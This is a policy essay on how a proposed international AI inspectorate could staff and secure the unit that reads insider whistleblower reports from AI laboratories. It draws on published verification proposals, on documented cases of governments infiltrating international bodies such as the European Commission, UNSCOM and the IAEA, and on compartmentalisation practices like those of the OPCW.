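# Staffing and Securing the Unit That Reads Insider Reports at an International AI Inspectorate

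## What the triage unit does and why its own staff are a risk

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) might cap the size of the models that laboratories train, or require certain safety tests before release. Governments that sign it will want evidence that the others are complying. Gathering and judging that evidence is called verification, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does much of this work for nuclear material. As of December 2026, an AI inspectorate, meaning an international body that checks whether states and laboratories keep an AI agreement, has only been proposed. The evidence about how one might work comes from published proposals and from older organisations with comparable problems.

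Some of an inspectorate's evidence would come from people inside the laboratories. An engineer may know that a training run went on three weeks longer than her employer declared, which no satellite photograph will show. A reporter is anyone who sends in such information, by name or anonymously. The triage unit is the small group of inspectorate staff who receive these reports first, judge them and decide what to pass on. A reader is a staff member with permission to see the raw report, which has its original wording, its attachments and any identifying details the reporter left in.

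Whoever reads the reports will be a citizen of some country. The governments that would own and fund the inspectorate and supply many of its staff include those with the strongest reasons to find out who had reported them. The reported state, the one whose laboratory or government a report accuses, may have one of its own nationals working in the same office as the person who opens the file.

### Insiders in the published proposals

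*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews to identify six largely independent "layers" for checking a state's large-scale AI work. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power draw. The other three use people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The hardware layers still need much research, but whistleblower programmes need very little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates these programmes highly feasible in under a year. If that is right, the reporting channel could open well before most of the rest of the system, and the triage unit would be handling dangerous material while the inspectorate was still hiring.

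These designs mostly address how to get information out of the laboratory. Ordinary encryption does little for an employee who works under video surveillance or on a compromised computer, so Baker and colleagues would require the state under inspection to send relevant employees, at intervals, to a building that the inspectorate secures. All visits would last the same length of time, so that an employee with something to report does not stand out. Inside, employees could check their employer's declarations on a supervised computer whose screen neither side's supervisor can see. The proposal's only provision for what happens after an employee has spoken is a phrase in a footnote, "strong internal processes for protecting confidentiality".

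*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest legal text on insider reporting. Article X of this draft treaty requires the inspectorate to keep secure and confidential reporting channels, anonymous if the reporter wishes. Member states may not retaliate against reporters or their families, and must offer them asylum or humanitarian protection. Officials may disclose a reporter's identity only when strictly necessary, and an unauthorised disclosure counts as a breach of the agreement. The article has no rule on who decides what is necessary, who holds the names or who opens the reports. A variant, *Article X* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains the same protections and also lacks these rules.

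Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are much more doubtful about whistleblower programmes. They expect them to help in fairly open settings, such as academic research in open societies, and to fail in military or secret government projects, where a state can restrict the work to loyal people, hide it from everyone in the programme, or threaten those who might talk. This is a serious objection to relying on insider reports alone, but a weaker one to using them alongside other evidence, because a state that must confine a violation to a few loyal people has fewer people to carry it out.

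The lack of discussion about who reads insider reports is a little odd, because the same literature covers readers elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest having a multinational committee inspect AI prompts and outputs that an automatic filter has flagged, using computers with no outside connection. They propose nothing similar for insider reports, which could get someone imprisoned.

### One report, from arrival to inspection

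Suppose an engineer sends a screenshot and writes, in her own language, that a training run passed the agreed limit (Scher and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ arithmetic operations) and that the extra computation ran on chips in a hall her employer had declared idle.

The message arrives on a server run by a systems administrator. The administrator doesn't need to read messages, but someone who can back up a disk can usually copy it, and connection logs may show when and from where the message was sent. An identity custodian then stores the engineer's name and contact details separately, controls access to them, and has no part in judging whether the report is true.

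The report then goes to a reader. If the reader does not know the language, an interpreter sees every word first, including phrasing that the engineer's colleagues might recognise. Interpreters with the right technical vocabulary are quite likely to be nationals of the reported state. A technical specialist has to judge whether the account is plausible, for example whether the hall could hold enough chips or whether the screenshot matches software that the laboratory uses. The best-qualified specialists have often worked in such laboratories, and some of the fields are very small. One academic told Baker and colleagues that perhaps a handful of groups in the United States do very good offensive research on hardware security, and that they know each other.

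The unit usually has questions for the engineer, and every message to her gives her employer another chance to notice. A manager then decides whether to drop the report, hold it until something else turns up, or act, which may not require an inspection. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues list steps that start with a request for clarification and escalate to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, a demand that the state switch off computing clusters during the inquiry. Even the mildest step can hurt the reporter, because when the inspectorate asks about that hall in that month, the laboratory learns what the inspectorate has heard.

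If the manager wants an inspection, the unit writes a sanitised report, which leaves out details that could identify the engineer. The case then goes to whoever authorises inspections, which in the draft treaty is an Executive Council of governments. Once the Council calls for a "challenge inspection" (an inspection of a suspected site), the host state has 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspectors need to know which building and hall to inspect, but not that an engineer wrote in or who the engineer is.

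Seven people have now handled some part of the matter, not counting anyone who covers for them during leave. Only the reader and the interpreter clearly needed the full text. Under the need-to-know rule, rank or clearance alone does not give someone access to information; their current task must also require it. Organisations apply this rule through compartments, which are sets of information open only to people named on a list.

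### The owners may be the accused

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China. They appoint the inspectorate's Director-General, can recall that person, and set and fund the budget. Each can also veto the inspectorate's decisions. Most frontier AI development takes place in these two countries, so insider reports would probably concern their laboratories more than any others. Because an inspection needs consensus, a report against an American or Chinese laboratory goes to a council where that laboratory's government has a veto. The website version, *Article X*, requires only a majority, which removes the veto in a council of three or more, though the laboratory's government keeps its seat.

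A more direct problem is that two paragraphs of the draft's Article X appear to conflict. One protects the reporter's identity. The other requires the inspectorate to give the United States and China all information it receives or generates, and says that it "does not filter or withhold information" from them. Read literally, the second paragraph would send the engineer's raw report to her own government if she is Chinese or American. A lawyer might argue that the specific protection overrides the general duty to share, but the article does not settle the question. Scher and colleagues justify the sharing on the grounds that both powers will insist on verification based on their own analysis. That is a fair reason to share chip registers and monitoring data, but it does not show that either power needs the names of informants. An explicit exception for those names would barely weaken the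 agreement.

Exposing a reporter would breach the treaty, but the Council decides on penalties by consensus, so either founding member could block a penalty against itself. A larger council would reduce this problem but not remove it, because an international inspectorate has no higher authority than its member states, and any of them may one day be the reported state.

These governments also supply people. Under the draft, every member state sends a representative to the division that polices research, and the two founding powers provide auditors for high-risk organisations. Such officials are often on secondment, meaning they work in the international body while remaining employees of their government. A seconded official can be a problem without being a spy, because she may have a career at home to return to.

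Insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access misuses it. A government may place that person in the job, as governments have done in other international bodies, or may recruit or coerce them later. Some insiders act for reasons of their own, and others are careless. Employers guard against this by vetting staff, which means checking their identity, history and vulnerabilities before and during access. They can also require two authorised people to act together to take a given action, a rule called two-person handling. To find a leak, they can plant a canary report, a fictitious report to which only someone with improper access would react. Vetting is harder for an inspectorate than for most employers, because the governments it has to protect itself from often hold the records that vetting relies on.

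### Why removing the name may not protect anyone

Deleting the engineer's name helps only if many other people could have written her report. A report that an inspectorate can use has to include details that perhaps a dozen people knew, such as a particular run, a date, a hall or an instruction from a manager. That is far fewer people than are listed as contributors to well-known models. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini.

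Two such facts expose a reporter far more than one does. Suppose a project has 200 people and a report contains two facts, each known to the reporter and eleven others. If knowing one fact had no bearing on knowing the other, an average of only 0.6 other people would know both (11 × 11 ÷ 199), and in just over half of such cases the reporter would be the only one. In practice, people on the same team tend to know the same facts, which leaves more suspects, but spelling habits, the date of the message and the choice of attachment narrow the field again. The employer also holds access logs that the triage unit never sees, so a reader who removes details has to guess how many suspects remain, which only the employer can count.

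The state may not need to narrow its suspects to one person. Harack and colleagues point out that its intelligence service might identify a reporter even if the inspectorate followed very strict security rules, and that potential reporters might be led to expect punishment for everyone who could have talked. That threat is easy to carry out against a group of twelve. Baker and colleagues expect that AI systems could take over enough engineering to reduce the number of people a large project needs, which would also shrink the group of possible sources.

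One way to protect insiders' identities is to collect almost no information from them. Harack and colleagues discuss a theoretical ideal in which each employee who visits a neutral site transmits a single bit, meaning "violation" or "no violation", and a system adds up many people's bits before anyone sees the result. This would hide individuals well if enough people took part, but it would not tell inspectors which building to visit. Most of the details that make a report worth acting on also point to its author, so the triage unit has to decide, case by case, how many of them to pass on.

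### Four different harms

**Retaliation** is the harm the draft treaty covers at greatest length, in a list that runs from dismissal and visa cancellation to imprisonment and violence. The reported state or the employer carries it out, and needs only a name or a short list of suspects to do so. Asylum helps a reporter who has left or can leave, but does much less for one whose parents and children are still at home.

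**Recruitment** is the risk if a rival state sees the report. The rival learns that a particular person has access to a laboratory and is willing to tell outsiders about it, which is what an intelligence officer wants to know. It has every reason to keep quiet, so the leak could go on for years without an obvious victim. Baker and colleagues expect states to tolerate formal whistleblower programmes, and even to let employees talk privately with inspectors, because these programmes look legitimate, unlike espionage. States would stop tolerating them if even a few reporters were recruited as spies.

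**Theft of laboratory secrets** is a risk even when reporters' names are removed, because an attachment may contain training code, a research method or the location of a sensitive facility. Any member state, friendly or hostile, might want that information. Baker and colleagues would limit the danger by excluding transfers of models, data and code from protected whistleblowing, except through technology that keeps the contents confidential. Staff who read the reports will still learn some sensitive information. Harack and colleagues observe that people who examine sensitive AI data for compliance can't have their memories wiped like a computer's, and consider barring them from working for any state or major AI firm for some years afterwards.

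**Suppression** can happen without a leak. A reader can mark a true report as not credible, an interpreter can soften the key sentence, or a manager can hold the file until the evidence has gone. The reporter, who may be anonymous and out of contact, never finds out. Article X of the draft treaty makes exposing a reporter a violation, but not suppressing a report. Letting fewer people see each report is the obvious defence against the other harms, but it also makes it easier for any one of those people to suppress it.

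### Whether better protection brings more reports

The best evidence that confidentiality affects how much an inspectorate is told comes from nuclear verification. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson (2019) studied governments that hold intelligence about another state's violations. Governments often keep such intelligence to themselves because, as Harack and colleagues summarise the problem, revealing it can also reveal how they obtained it. Carnegie and Carson argued that an international body can ease this dilemma if it can act on secrets without spreading them. They assembled new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and analysed all nuclear proliferation cases. After the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, states shared more with it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

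This is observational evidence from a single organisation, and the IAEA was changing in other ways too. In 1997, for instance, its board approved a new model agreement that gave inspectors wider access to look for undeclared material. Governments may have shared more partly because they thought the agency could now act on what they told it.

The study is also about states, so applying it to individual reporters is an inference. States and individuals seem to have a similar motive, since both withhold information for fear of what sharing it would reveal. But a government deals with an inspectorate for decades and can watch how it treats one secret before offering the next. An engineer will probably report once, cannot see inside the triage unit, and has far more to lose than an intelligence source. Better protection might therefore matter more to her but change her behaviour less, unless she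 can tell that it exists.

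## How governments have got inside international bodies

A government that wants to know what an international body has learned can recruit someone who already works there, place its own officer on the staff, or put pressure on an employee through their family or career. Sometimes a government obtains a body's confidential papers and nobody outside can say how. Cases of these four kinds have occurred at the European Commission, a technology company, the International Criminal Court, the UN's arms inspectorate for Iraq, UN agencies in Yemen and the IAEA. Some are more relevant to a triage unit than others. Most of the governments wanted policy drafts or inspection plans. Saudi Arabia, which used employees of the technology company, wanted to identify the people behind anonymous messages, and a state named in an insider's report would want the same from a triage unit.

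### Hungarian officers in Brussels

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, employs nationals of every member state. In the 2010s Hungary's foreign intelligence agency, the Information Office, tried to recruit some of the Hungarians among them. *Inside the Fall of Viktor Orbán's Secret Brussels Spy Network* (Panyi, 2025) reconstructs the operation from interviews with more than a dozen people, including officials the agency had tried to recruit. About half a dozen officers worked under cover as diplomats at Hungary's mission to the EU, and used this cover to try to recruit Hungarians, not foreigners. According to a source familiar with the agency, it used state databases, open sources and background studies to profile every Hungarian citizen at the Commission who had potential intelligence value, then chose which ones to approach.

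An officer whom Panyi calls E. did some of the groundwork in 2013 and 2014. E. claimed to be new in Brussels, asked one Commission official for introductions to other Hungarians, and kept insisting that they meet for coffee. E. told a second official, who was handling a matter on which the Commission and the Hungarian government disagreed, that the foreign ministry wanted to consult him in Budapest. Shortly before the meeting, a caller moved it from the ministry to a café in a shopping mall. One person turned up instead of the promised three or four, with a business card that had no job title. This person asked the official for internal Commission documents, saying they were both Hungarians working for the same goal. The official refused and left.

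V., who ran the network, was more patient. Between 2015 and 2017 he met another official two to four times a year, usually in a park, to chat about EU affairs and gossip. Then he produced a document that would have made the official a formal "secret collaborator" of the agency. V. knew money would not tempt him, so he offered to find funding for an organisation the official cared about, but the official turned him down too.

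It is hard to say what Hungary gained. Several Hungarian staff who worked on economic files complained that the officers told them which passages of Commission documents to rewrite or remove. The equivalent in a triage unit would be asking staff to mark a true report as not credible. A media company that had sought the Commission's help against the Hungarian government believed that details of a closed meeting had leaked to Budapest, and suspected a Hungarian on the Commission's team, but this remained a suspicion. Panyi does not know how many people the agency recruited.

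The operation failed mainly because its officers were careless. Budapest sent them tasks with deadlines as short as a day, so they began prompting their contacts by text message and other unencrypted means. V. approached people so openly that some EU employees alerted the authorities. By 2017 he had been exposed, along with the rest of the network.

The Commission began its own inquiry after the press investigation appeared in October 2025. A Commission spokesman announced the main conclusions on 8 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Allegations of internal spying by Hungary* (2026). The written conclusions, dated April, leaked in July, and Telex's *Hungarian spy ring targeted EU officials, Commission probe concludes* (2026) includes extracts. The Commission confirmed that Hungary had sent intelligence officers to its mission, and that they had approached Hungarian officials to collect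 detailed information about the Commission's work. It could not attribute responsibility to anyone beyond the officers, and it knew of no serious security breach. According to TVP World's *Hungary spy scandal resurfaces*, it also found no evidence that the officers had recruited any staff. The Hungarian government has denied the allegations.

The sources disagree about dates. In the extracts that Telex quotes, the Commission says that the officers arrived between 2013 and 2016 and that, to the best of its knowledge, the activity ended in 2016. Panyi dates the events from 2012 to 2018, and Euronews' *Leaked EU document confirms Hungarian spy ring, renews pressure on Commissioner Várhelyi* (2026) gives that longer period when describing the Commission's document. The official remembers meetings with V. continuing into 2017. If that is correct, the Commission's inquiry missed at least a year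 of activity, including the exposure of the man in charge.

The finding about recruitment also calls for caution. One of Panyi's sources said that V.'s secret collaborators suffered when his cover failed, which implies that he had some. The source may have meant Hungarian ministry officials posted to the mission, some of whom the agency had also persuaded to cooperate. In that case, both accounts could be right. But the Commission said it had only limited tools, and it was asking about events a decade old. It would probably have needed a confession or a file from Budapest to establish that one of its staff had been an agent.

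A triage unit should worry about the profiling more than about any one clumsy approach. A state named in a report will probably know which of its citizens work at the inspectorate. It can look up their relatives, debts and career prospects at home, and it needs only one of these employees to cooperate. The officials who spoke to Panyi had all refused, but anyone who accepted would have had little reason to give an interview.

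### Saudi Arabia's informants at Twitter

In 2014 and 2015, two employees of Twitter (now X) looked up private account details on behalf of Saudi Arabia. The US Justice Department set out the case in a criminal complaint unsealed in November 2019. One employee, Ahmad Abouammo, managed partnerships with media and public figures in the Middle East. A Saudi official gave him a luxury watch and later several hundred thousand dollars, and Abouammo looked up the email address and phone number of a prominent anonymous critic of the royal family.

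The other, Ali Alzabarah, was an engineer whose job was to keep the service running. Between May and November 2015 he opened the data of more than 6,000 accounts, including at least 33 that Saudi police had already asked Twitter about through the official channel for emergency requests. The data could include email addresses, phone numbers and the IP addresses people had logged in from, which is often enough to find a person.

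Twitter seems to have had help catching Alzabarah. *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned the company about him. Managers confronted him in December 2015 and put him on leave, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. He has not stood trial. A jury in San Francisco convicted Abouammo in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other charges, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in December 2024. A year later the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether San Francisco was the right place to try him on one of the charges, falsifying a record during the investigation.

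The harm to individual account holders is harder to prove. In 2021 a Saudi court sentenced Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker who had run an anonymous satirical account, to 20 years in prison. His family believes the Saudi authorities identified him through the informants at Twitter. That is plausible, but the authorities could have found him in other ways.

This case is the closest match to a search for the person behind an insider report, because the government already had the messages and lacked only the names. Alzabarah's job resembled that of a triage unit's systems administrator, who can often see the records that show who sent a message. The scale is different, though. An unusual number of lookups might expose an employee who opens 6,000 accounts, but a state named in a report would probably need to identify only one sender. Abouammo is a closer comparison in this respect, since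 he looked up very few accounts and dealt with prominent users as part of his job.

### Officers on secondment and under false names

Panyi found that after E., the Hungarian officer who had collected contacts in Brussels, left the mission, the Information Office delegated E. as a "national expert" to a counterintelligence unit in one of the EU's security departments. E. had previously looked for recruits among EU staff, which the unit was supposed to prevent.

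The official who had refused to hand over documents came across E.'s name in an internal directory. He and the colleague whom E. had kept inviting for coffee wrote to the Commission's security department, and he gave a member of its staff a full account by phone. The staff member thanked him but did not consider the matter serious, because E. had not worked on anything relevant to Hungary and the secondment would end in a few days. One of the two officials told Panyi that E. had had access to everything in the EU's internal security system, including the entire personnel database. That is an outsider's estimate and may be too high, but if it is roughly right, the posting would have been useful to an agency that was profiling Hungarian staff.

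The Hungarian government nominated E., an officer, to that unit, and the EU accepted, as it does with other seconded experts, so nothing had to be forged. An inspectorate that takes seconded staff will receive similar nominations, and will have to judge a candidate whose past the nominating government can describe as it likes. It will also need to act when its own staff recognise somebody. The two Hungarian officials knew more about E. than the security department did, but the department does not seem to have made much use of what they knew.

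A Russian intelligence officer spent about a decade building a false Brazilian identity and nearly joined the International Criminal Court in The Hague. He had taken a master's degree at Johns Hopkins University in Washington, and in April 2022 he flew to the Netherlands as Viktor Muller Ferreira to start an internship at the court. Dutch immigration officers refused him entry and sent him back to Brazil, where a court imprisoned him for using false documents. The Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, announced the case in June 2022 and identified him as Sergey Cherkasov, an officer of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU.

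The court was then investigating alleged war crimes in Ukraine. The AIVD warned that an intern might have reached the court's buildings and computer systems, collected information and looked for people to recruit. He never started work, so he did no known harm there. But the court had accepted him, and it was the host country's intelligence service that stopped him. An inspectorate would also depend on its host for this protection, which is less reassuring if the host has its own interests in the AI agreement.

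Cherkasov's case shows that a false passport can defeat a rule based on nationality. If the court had barred Russians from working on cases that involved Russia, the rule would not have applied to him, because on paper he was Brazilian. Such rules still make infiltration harder, because without them a government can simply nominate an official instead of spending ten years building a false identity for one.

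### Iraqi agents in the UN inspectorate

The best precedent for an inspectorate facing a determined intelligence service is UNSCOM, the United Nations Special Commission. The Security Council set it up in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and to support the IAEA's work on the nuclear programme. Iraq hid much of what it had, so the inspectors' next destination was one of the most useful things it could learn.

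Phillips (2002), in *Disarming Iraq*, a policy paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, wrote that Iraqi agents had planted spies in UNSCOM's Baghdad operations. His best-known example involves Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and head of Iraq's secret weapons programmes, who fled to Jordan in August 1995. When Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat in charge of UNSCOM, came to question him, Kamel supposedly recognised Ekéus's interpreter as a spy he had placed in UNSCOM himself. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* had already printed a version in which Kamel swore at the interpreter and refused to speak in front of his own agents.

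The surviving record does not support this version. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* describes a meeting of about three hours in Amman on the evening of 22 August 1995. It lists as present Ekéus, one official each from UNSCOM and the IAEA, and an interpreter from the court of the King of Jordan. It does not mention an outburst or an Iraqi agent. Both accounts could be true if Kamel had rejected UNSCOM's interpreter earlier and the court then supplied a replacement, but that is a guess. The story is too uncertain to count as a proven case of a spy hearing a defector's testimony.

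Ekéus's own account of the leaks is more modest and probably more useful. In Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000), an interview he gave after leaving UNSCOM, he recalled a concern that somebody was passing information back to Iraq, "not details, but warnings" about what a team intended to do. In response, he made sure that only he, the mission planner and the operations officer knew the next inspection target. The inspectors learned where they were going only after they reached Iraq.

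That still left clues when UNSCOM had to train divers to recover missile guidance parts that Iraq had thrown into the Tigris. The people in training could work out that the job involved water, and those on the aircraft could see the rubber suits. A triage unit would have the same trouble if it suddenly asked for a specialist in one laboratory's software, because people who had never seen the report could guess where it came from.

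Spies were one of several ways Iraq could learn of an inspection. In an earlier interview, *Rolf Ekeus* (Krasno 1998), Ekéus described eavesdropping so intensive that UNSCOM built protected rooms for conversation inside its Baghdad centre. Iraqi agents also bugged hotel rooms and tapped telephones. When inspectors needed a helicopter to reach a distant site, Iraq demanded 15 hours' notice so that its air defences would not fire on the helicopter.

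Phillips cites a panel of former inspectors who concluded that only half a dozen of UNSCOM's 260 inspections had surprised the Iraqis. He was arguing against a return to inspections that he thought were too weak, and he quoted inspectors who agreed. Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence of infiltration, because nobody can say how many of the other inspections an insider gave away and how many Iraq learned of through a microphone or a flight notice. A triage unit that finds a reported state well informed will face the same uncertainty, and may waste months suspecting its interpreter when the state has been tapping a telephone.

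Honest staff can also reveal secrets. Ekéus told Krasno that experts from different countries might keep their national secrets for a month or two, but would then start comparing how they had done things at home. He thought this was why China declined to lend UNSCOM its missile experts. Each expert signed a contract to report only to him and not to inform their government. He believed most kept to it, though he said some might have talked a little.

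Other insiders take their knowledge home when they leave. Phillips writes that the official in charge of Iraq's nuclear safeguards had previously been an IAEA inspector, and boasted of using what he learned in that job to deceive the agency's inspectors. Nothing suggests that Iraq planned this when he joined the agency. A former reader who returned to a government post would know how the triage unit judges reports and which details it usually removes, even if she never disclosed a name.

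### Pressure on staff and their families

Coercion is hard to document because victims have strong reasons to keep quiet. The clearest recent case involving UN employees is in Yemen, where the Houthi movement controls the capital, Sanaa. Houthi security forces have detained Yemeni employees of UN agencies since 2021, with many arrests in June 2024 and more in 2025. By late 2025 the UN counted 59 of its staff in Houthi detention. The Houthis accuse them of spying, which the UN denies. One detainee, a World Food Programme employee, died in custody in February 2025.

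Foreign staff were also at some risk, but most of them could leave the country, while the Yemeni employees lived there with their families. The case shows how much pressure a government can put on local staff, but not what it gains, because it is not publicly known whether any detainee gave up confidential information. A triage unit could avoid some of this pressure by having no staff or offices in a reported state, but its employees might still have parents or other relatives there whom the government could threaten.

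Iraq showed how far such pressure can go. Phillips quotes David Kay, an IAEA inspector, on the first Iraqi defector after the Gulf War, who had revealed the basics of one method of enriching uranium. The man had staged his own death on the road to Mosul to hide his defection, but a journalist printed the story less than two months after he got out. "His entire family down to second cousins were killed," Kay recalled. The leak came through the press, and the victims were the relatives of a source, not of a UN employee. But a government willing to kill a source's family could credibly threaten a reader's family too. According to Iraqi documents that UNSCOM seized, 85 percent of the scientists who defected chose not to contact Western governments.

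Inside the EU the pressure was much milder. One Hungarian official at the Commission had worked on a document critical of the Hungarian government. The official told Panyi that Olivér Várhelyi, then Hungary's ambassador to the EU, had complained to their superior that they were hostile to that government. Panyi does not know whether Várhelyi had used intelligence reports to identify the official. Várhelyi, who later became a European Commissioner, has said he had no knowledge of the alleged spying, and TVP World reports that the inquiry cleared him of personal wrongdoing. An ambassador can make such a complaint openly, but it would still be unwelcome to a seconded official who needs a job at home in two years.

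Coercion differs from the other routes in that a coerced reader may have been honest when the inspectorate hired her, and no background check would have found anything wrong. The threat can come years later, after a relative moves back to the reported state or a government changes. Staff therefore need to be able to disclose a threat without automatically losing their jobs, since someone who expects dismissal will probably hide it.

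### Confidential reports in Tehran

In January 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2022 that the archive contained confidential IAEA reports, some with notes in Persian. According to the newspaper, the reports had circulated among senior Iranian officials between 2004 and 2006, when the agency was investigating whether Iran had worked on nuclear weapons.

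Israel had an obvious interest in publicising these papers, so their origin called for some caution. In June 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, removed most of the doubt about the central point by confirming that Iranian authorities had held confidential agency documents. How they obtained them is still unknown. A staff member could have copied them, a government that had received them could have passed them on, or someone could have broken into a computer or an office.

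The papers would have helped Iran prepare for its inspectors. An official who knows what the agency suspects can work out which questions are coming, agree on a story with colleagues and adjust the paperwork. Iraq had done something similar with UNSCOM, in a strategy Phillips describes as "cheat and retreat", admitting only what the inspectors already knew. To do this well, a government needs to know what the inspectors know. A leaked insider report would show the laboratory which violation to hide, even if the triage unit had removed every trace of the reporter.

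More than ten years passed between the circulation of the documents and Israel's seizure of the archive, and the public did not learn of the leak for another four. Anyone who gave the agency information during that time could not take the leak into account. Carnegie and Carson found that governments shared more intelligence after the IAEA strengthened its protection, but this effect depends on what those governments believed about the agency's security. An unnoticed leak does not change that belief, so an inspectorate could keep attracting reports while failing to protect the people who send them.

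Not knowing how the papers got out also limits what a triage unit can learn from the case. If a staff member was responsible, letting fewer people read the papers and keeping better records of access might have helped. If a member government passed them on, those measures would have done little, and the remedy would have been to send governments less information. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China all the information the inspectorate receives, so an AI inspectorate would have to consider both possibilities from the start.

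### Why the cases give no infiltration rate

Most of these operations came to light through luck, carelessness or another country's intelligence service. V. pestered people until they complained, the AIVD identified Cherkasov, and Israeli agents happened to take the IAEA's papers when they seized the archive. The known cases therefore come from operations that failed or whose results someone later stole. They would not include a competent agent who copied a few documents a year until retirement.

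The number of agents discovered in an international body cannot be turned into an estimate of how many there were, because nobody knows the true chance of catching one. If an organisation has a one-in-ten chance of ever catching any given agent and has five on its staff, it will catch none of them 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With ten agents, it would catch one on average. If the chance were one in two, it would catch one on average with only two agents.

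A triage unit's risk would depend heavily on the missing rate. In the earlier example, seven people handled some part of the engineer's report. If each had an independent 2% chance of working for a hostile government, there would be a 13% chance that at least one did. At 5% each, the chance would be 30%. The public evidence does not favour either figure, and hostile governments may take more interest in the staff of a body that holds informants' names than in the staff of most other bodies.

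The sample is also skewed towards certain governments. Western intelligence services, courts and journalists supplied most of the evidence, and they have more reason to expose Russia, Iran or Iraq than their own side. The American use of UNSCOM to spy on Iraq did become public, however, and led the UN to change how it staffed UNSCOM's successor. Hans Blix, who ran the successor, said as his inspectors arrived in Baghdad that he could not rule out spies on his team and would order any he found to leave, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy.

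## Dividing a report so that few people see all of it

An inspectorate can never be sure it has found every spy on its staff, so it also has to limit what any one employee can see. The usual method is to split each report and give each person only the part their task requires. Chemical weapons inspectors, British police forces and the developers of whistleblowing software all do some version of this. But they designed their systems for other threats, and a triage unit could not adopt any of them unchanged.

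### The procedure and the roles

A workable order of steps would be:

1. As a message arrives, software separates the reporter's name and contact details from everything else, gives both parts the same case number and encrypts them for different people. Only the identity custodian can open the part with the name.
2. A manager opens a compartment for the case and lists who may enter it, for what task and until what date. The manager does not have to be on the list.
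3. One or two readers open the raw report on a computer with no outside connection. If neither knows the language, an interpreter joins the list for that job alone.
4. The readers write the sanitised report. They add their own view of how credible the account is, since hardly anyone after them will see the original wording.
5. Analysts and inspectors receive only the sanitised report. An analyst with a question sends it to a reader, who checks the raw report and answers that question.
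6. The system records who opened each part and when. Once a person's task is over, the manager takes them off the list and the unit destroys any working copies.

The table shows how much of a report each role would see. It is a design, not a description of an existing body.

| Role | Name and contact details | Raw text | Attachments | Sanitised report | Access logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity custodian | Yes | No | No | No | No |
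| Reader | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, as its author | No |
| Interpreter | No | Passages to translate | Only if they need translating | No | No |
| Technical specialist | No | No | An extract, if a reader agrees | The relevant part | No |
| Manager | On request, if the custodian approves | No | No | Yes | No |
| Analyst | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Inspector | No | No | No | What the visit requires | No |
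| Systems administrator | Encrypted copy | Encrypted copy | Encrypted copy | Encrypted copy | Keeps the system running, cannot edit entries |
| Security auditor | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Nobody routinely has both the reporter's name and the raw text. This safeguard is limited because people can identify themselves in the text when they sign their messages, mention their job titles or describe what they did on a particular day.

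Splitting the report also makes it harder to protect the reporter. The custodian knows who she is but not what she has alleged, and the reader knows the allegation but not whether she has children in the reported state, so neither can judge how much danger she is in. The unit could have the reader send the custodian a danger rating for each case, without the details, and let the custodian decide whether the reporter needs help.

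### Need-to-know at the chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects military sites and factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so its staff handle the secrets of governments that distrust one another. The *OPCW Policy on Confidentiality* (2017) sorts confidential information into three levels by the harm disclosure could do. Disclosing "Restricted" information would be prejudicial to a state, company, person or the Convention. Disclosing "Protected" information would cause substantial damage, and disclosing "Highly Protected" information would cause serious damage.

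These levels determine how staff store, copy and send a document, but who may read it depends on need-to-know. Each job description sets out what confidential information the job involves, and staff also need written permission, case by case, to read Highly Protected material.

Much of the remaining protection comes from routine office procedures. Staff log in individually, so that nobody can open a file in a colleague's name, and the system records the date and time. Copying a Highly Protected document normally requires a senior colleague's recorded consent, and every copy is numbered. Files about a particular site use a code instead of its name, as far as verification allows. Under the *Confidentiality Supplement to the OPCW Declarations Handbook* (2008), if the title of a confidential paper is also confidential, the paper is called only "a document" in the fax sent to have a government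 collect it.

A triage unit could copy nearly all of this. The site codes would be especially useful, because a clerk who saw a laboratory's name on a new folder would know that somebody there had probably talked.

Other OPCW rules would be dangerous in a triage unit, because they protect information on behalf of the state it concerns. The OPCW must tell a state at least 30 days before giving an employee access to confidential information about activities on that state's territory. If a triage unit did this, the reported state would learn from the notice that a report had arrived and who was about to read it. The unit could avoid revealing the timing by giving every state a standing list of readers, but each state's intelligence service would then have a short list of people to approach.

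The OPCW policy also lists member states, inspections and the staff's own analysis as sources of confidential information, but it has no category for a person who writes in on her own account. A state that supplies information chooses its classification, and nobody may lower it without that state's written consent. A triage unit could give reporters a similar right by asking them which details would identify them. A reporter usually knows better than anyone reading the report who else knew those details, but she can misjudge this, and an anonymous reporter may never reply.

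Secrecy agreements also need a longer term. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the Convention, gives staff a general duty not to disclose secrets even after they leave, but their individual agreements expire five years after their employment ends. That may be long enough to protect a factory's production data, but it would be too short to protect the name of a reporter whose family still lives in the reported state.

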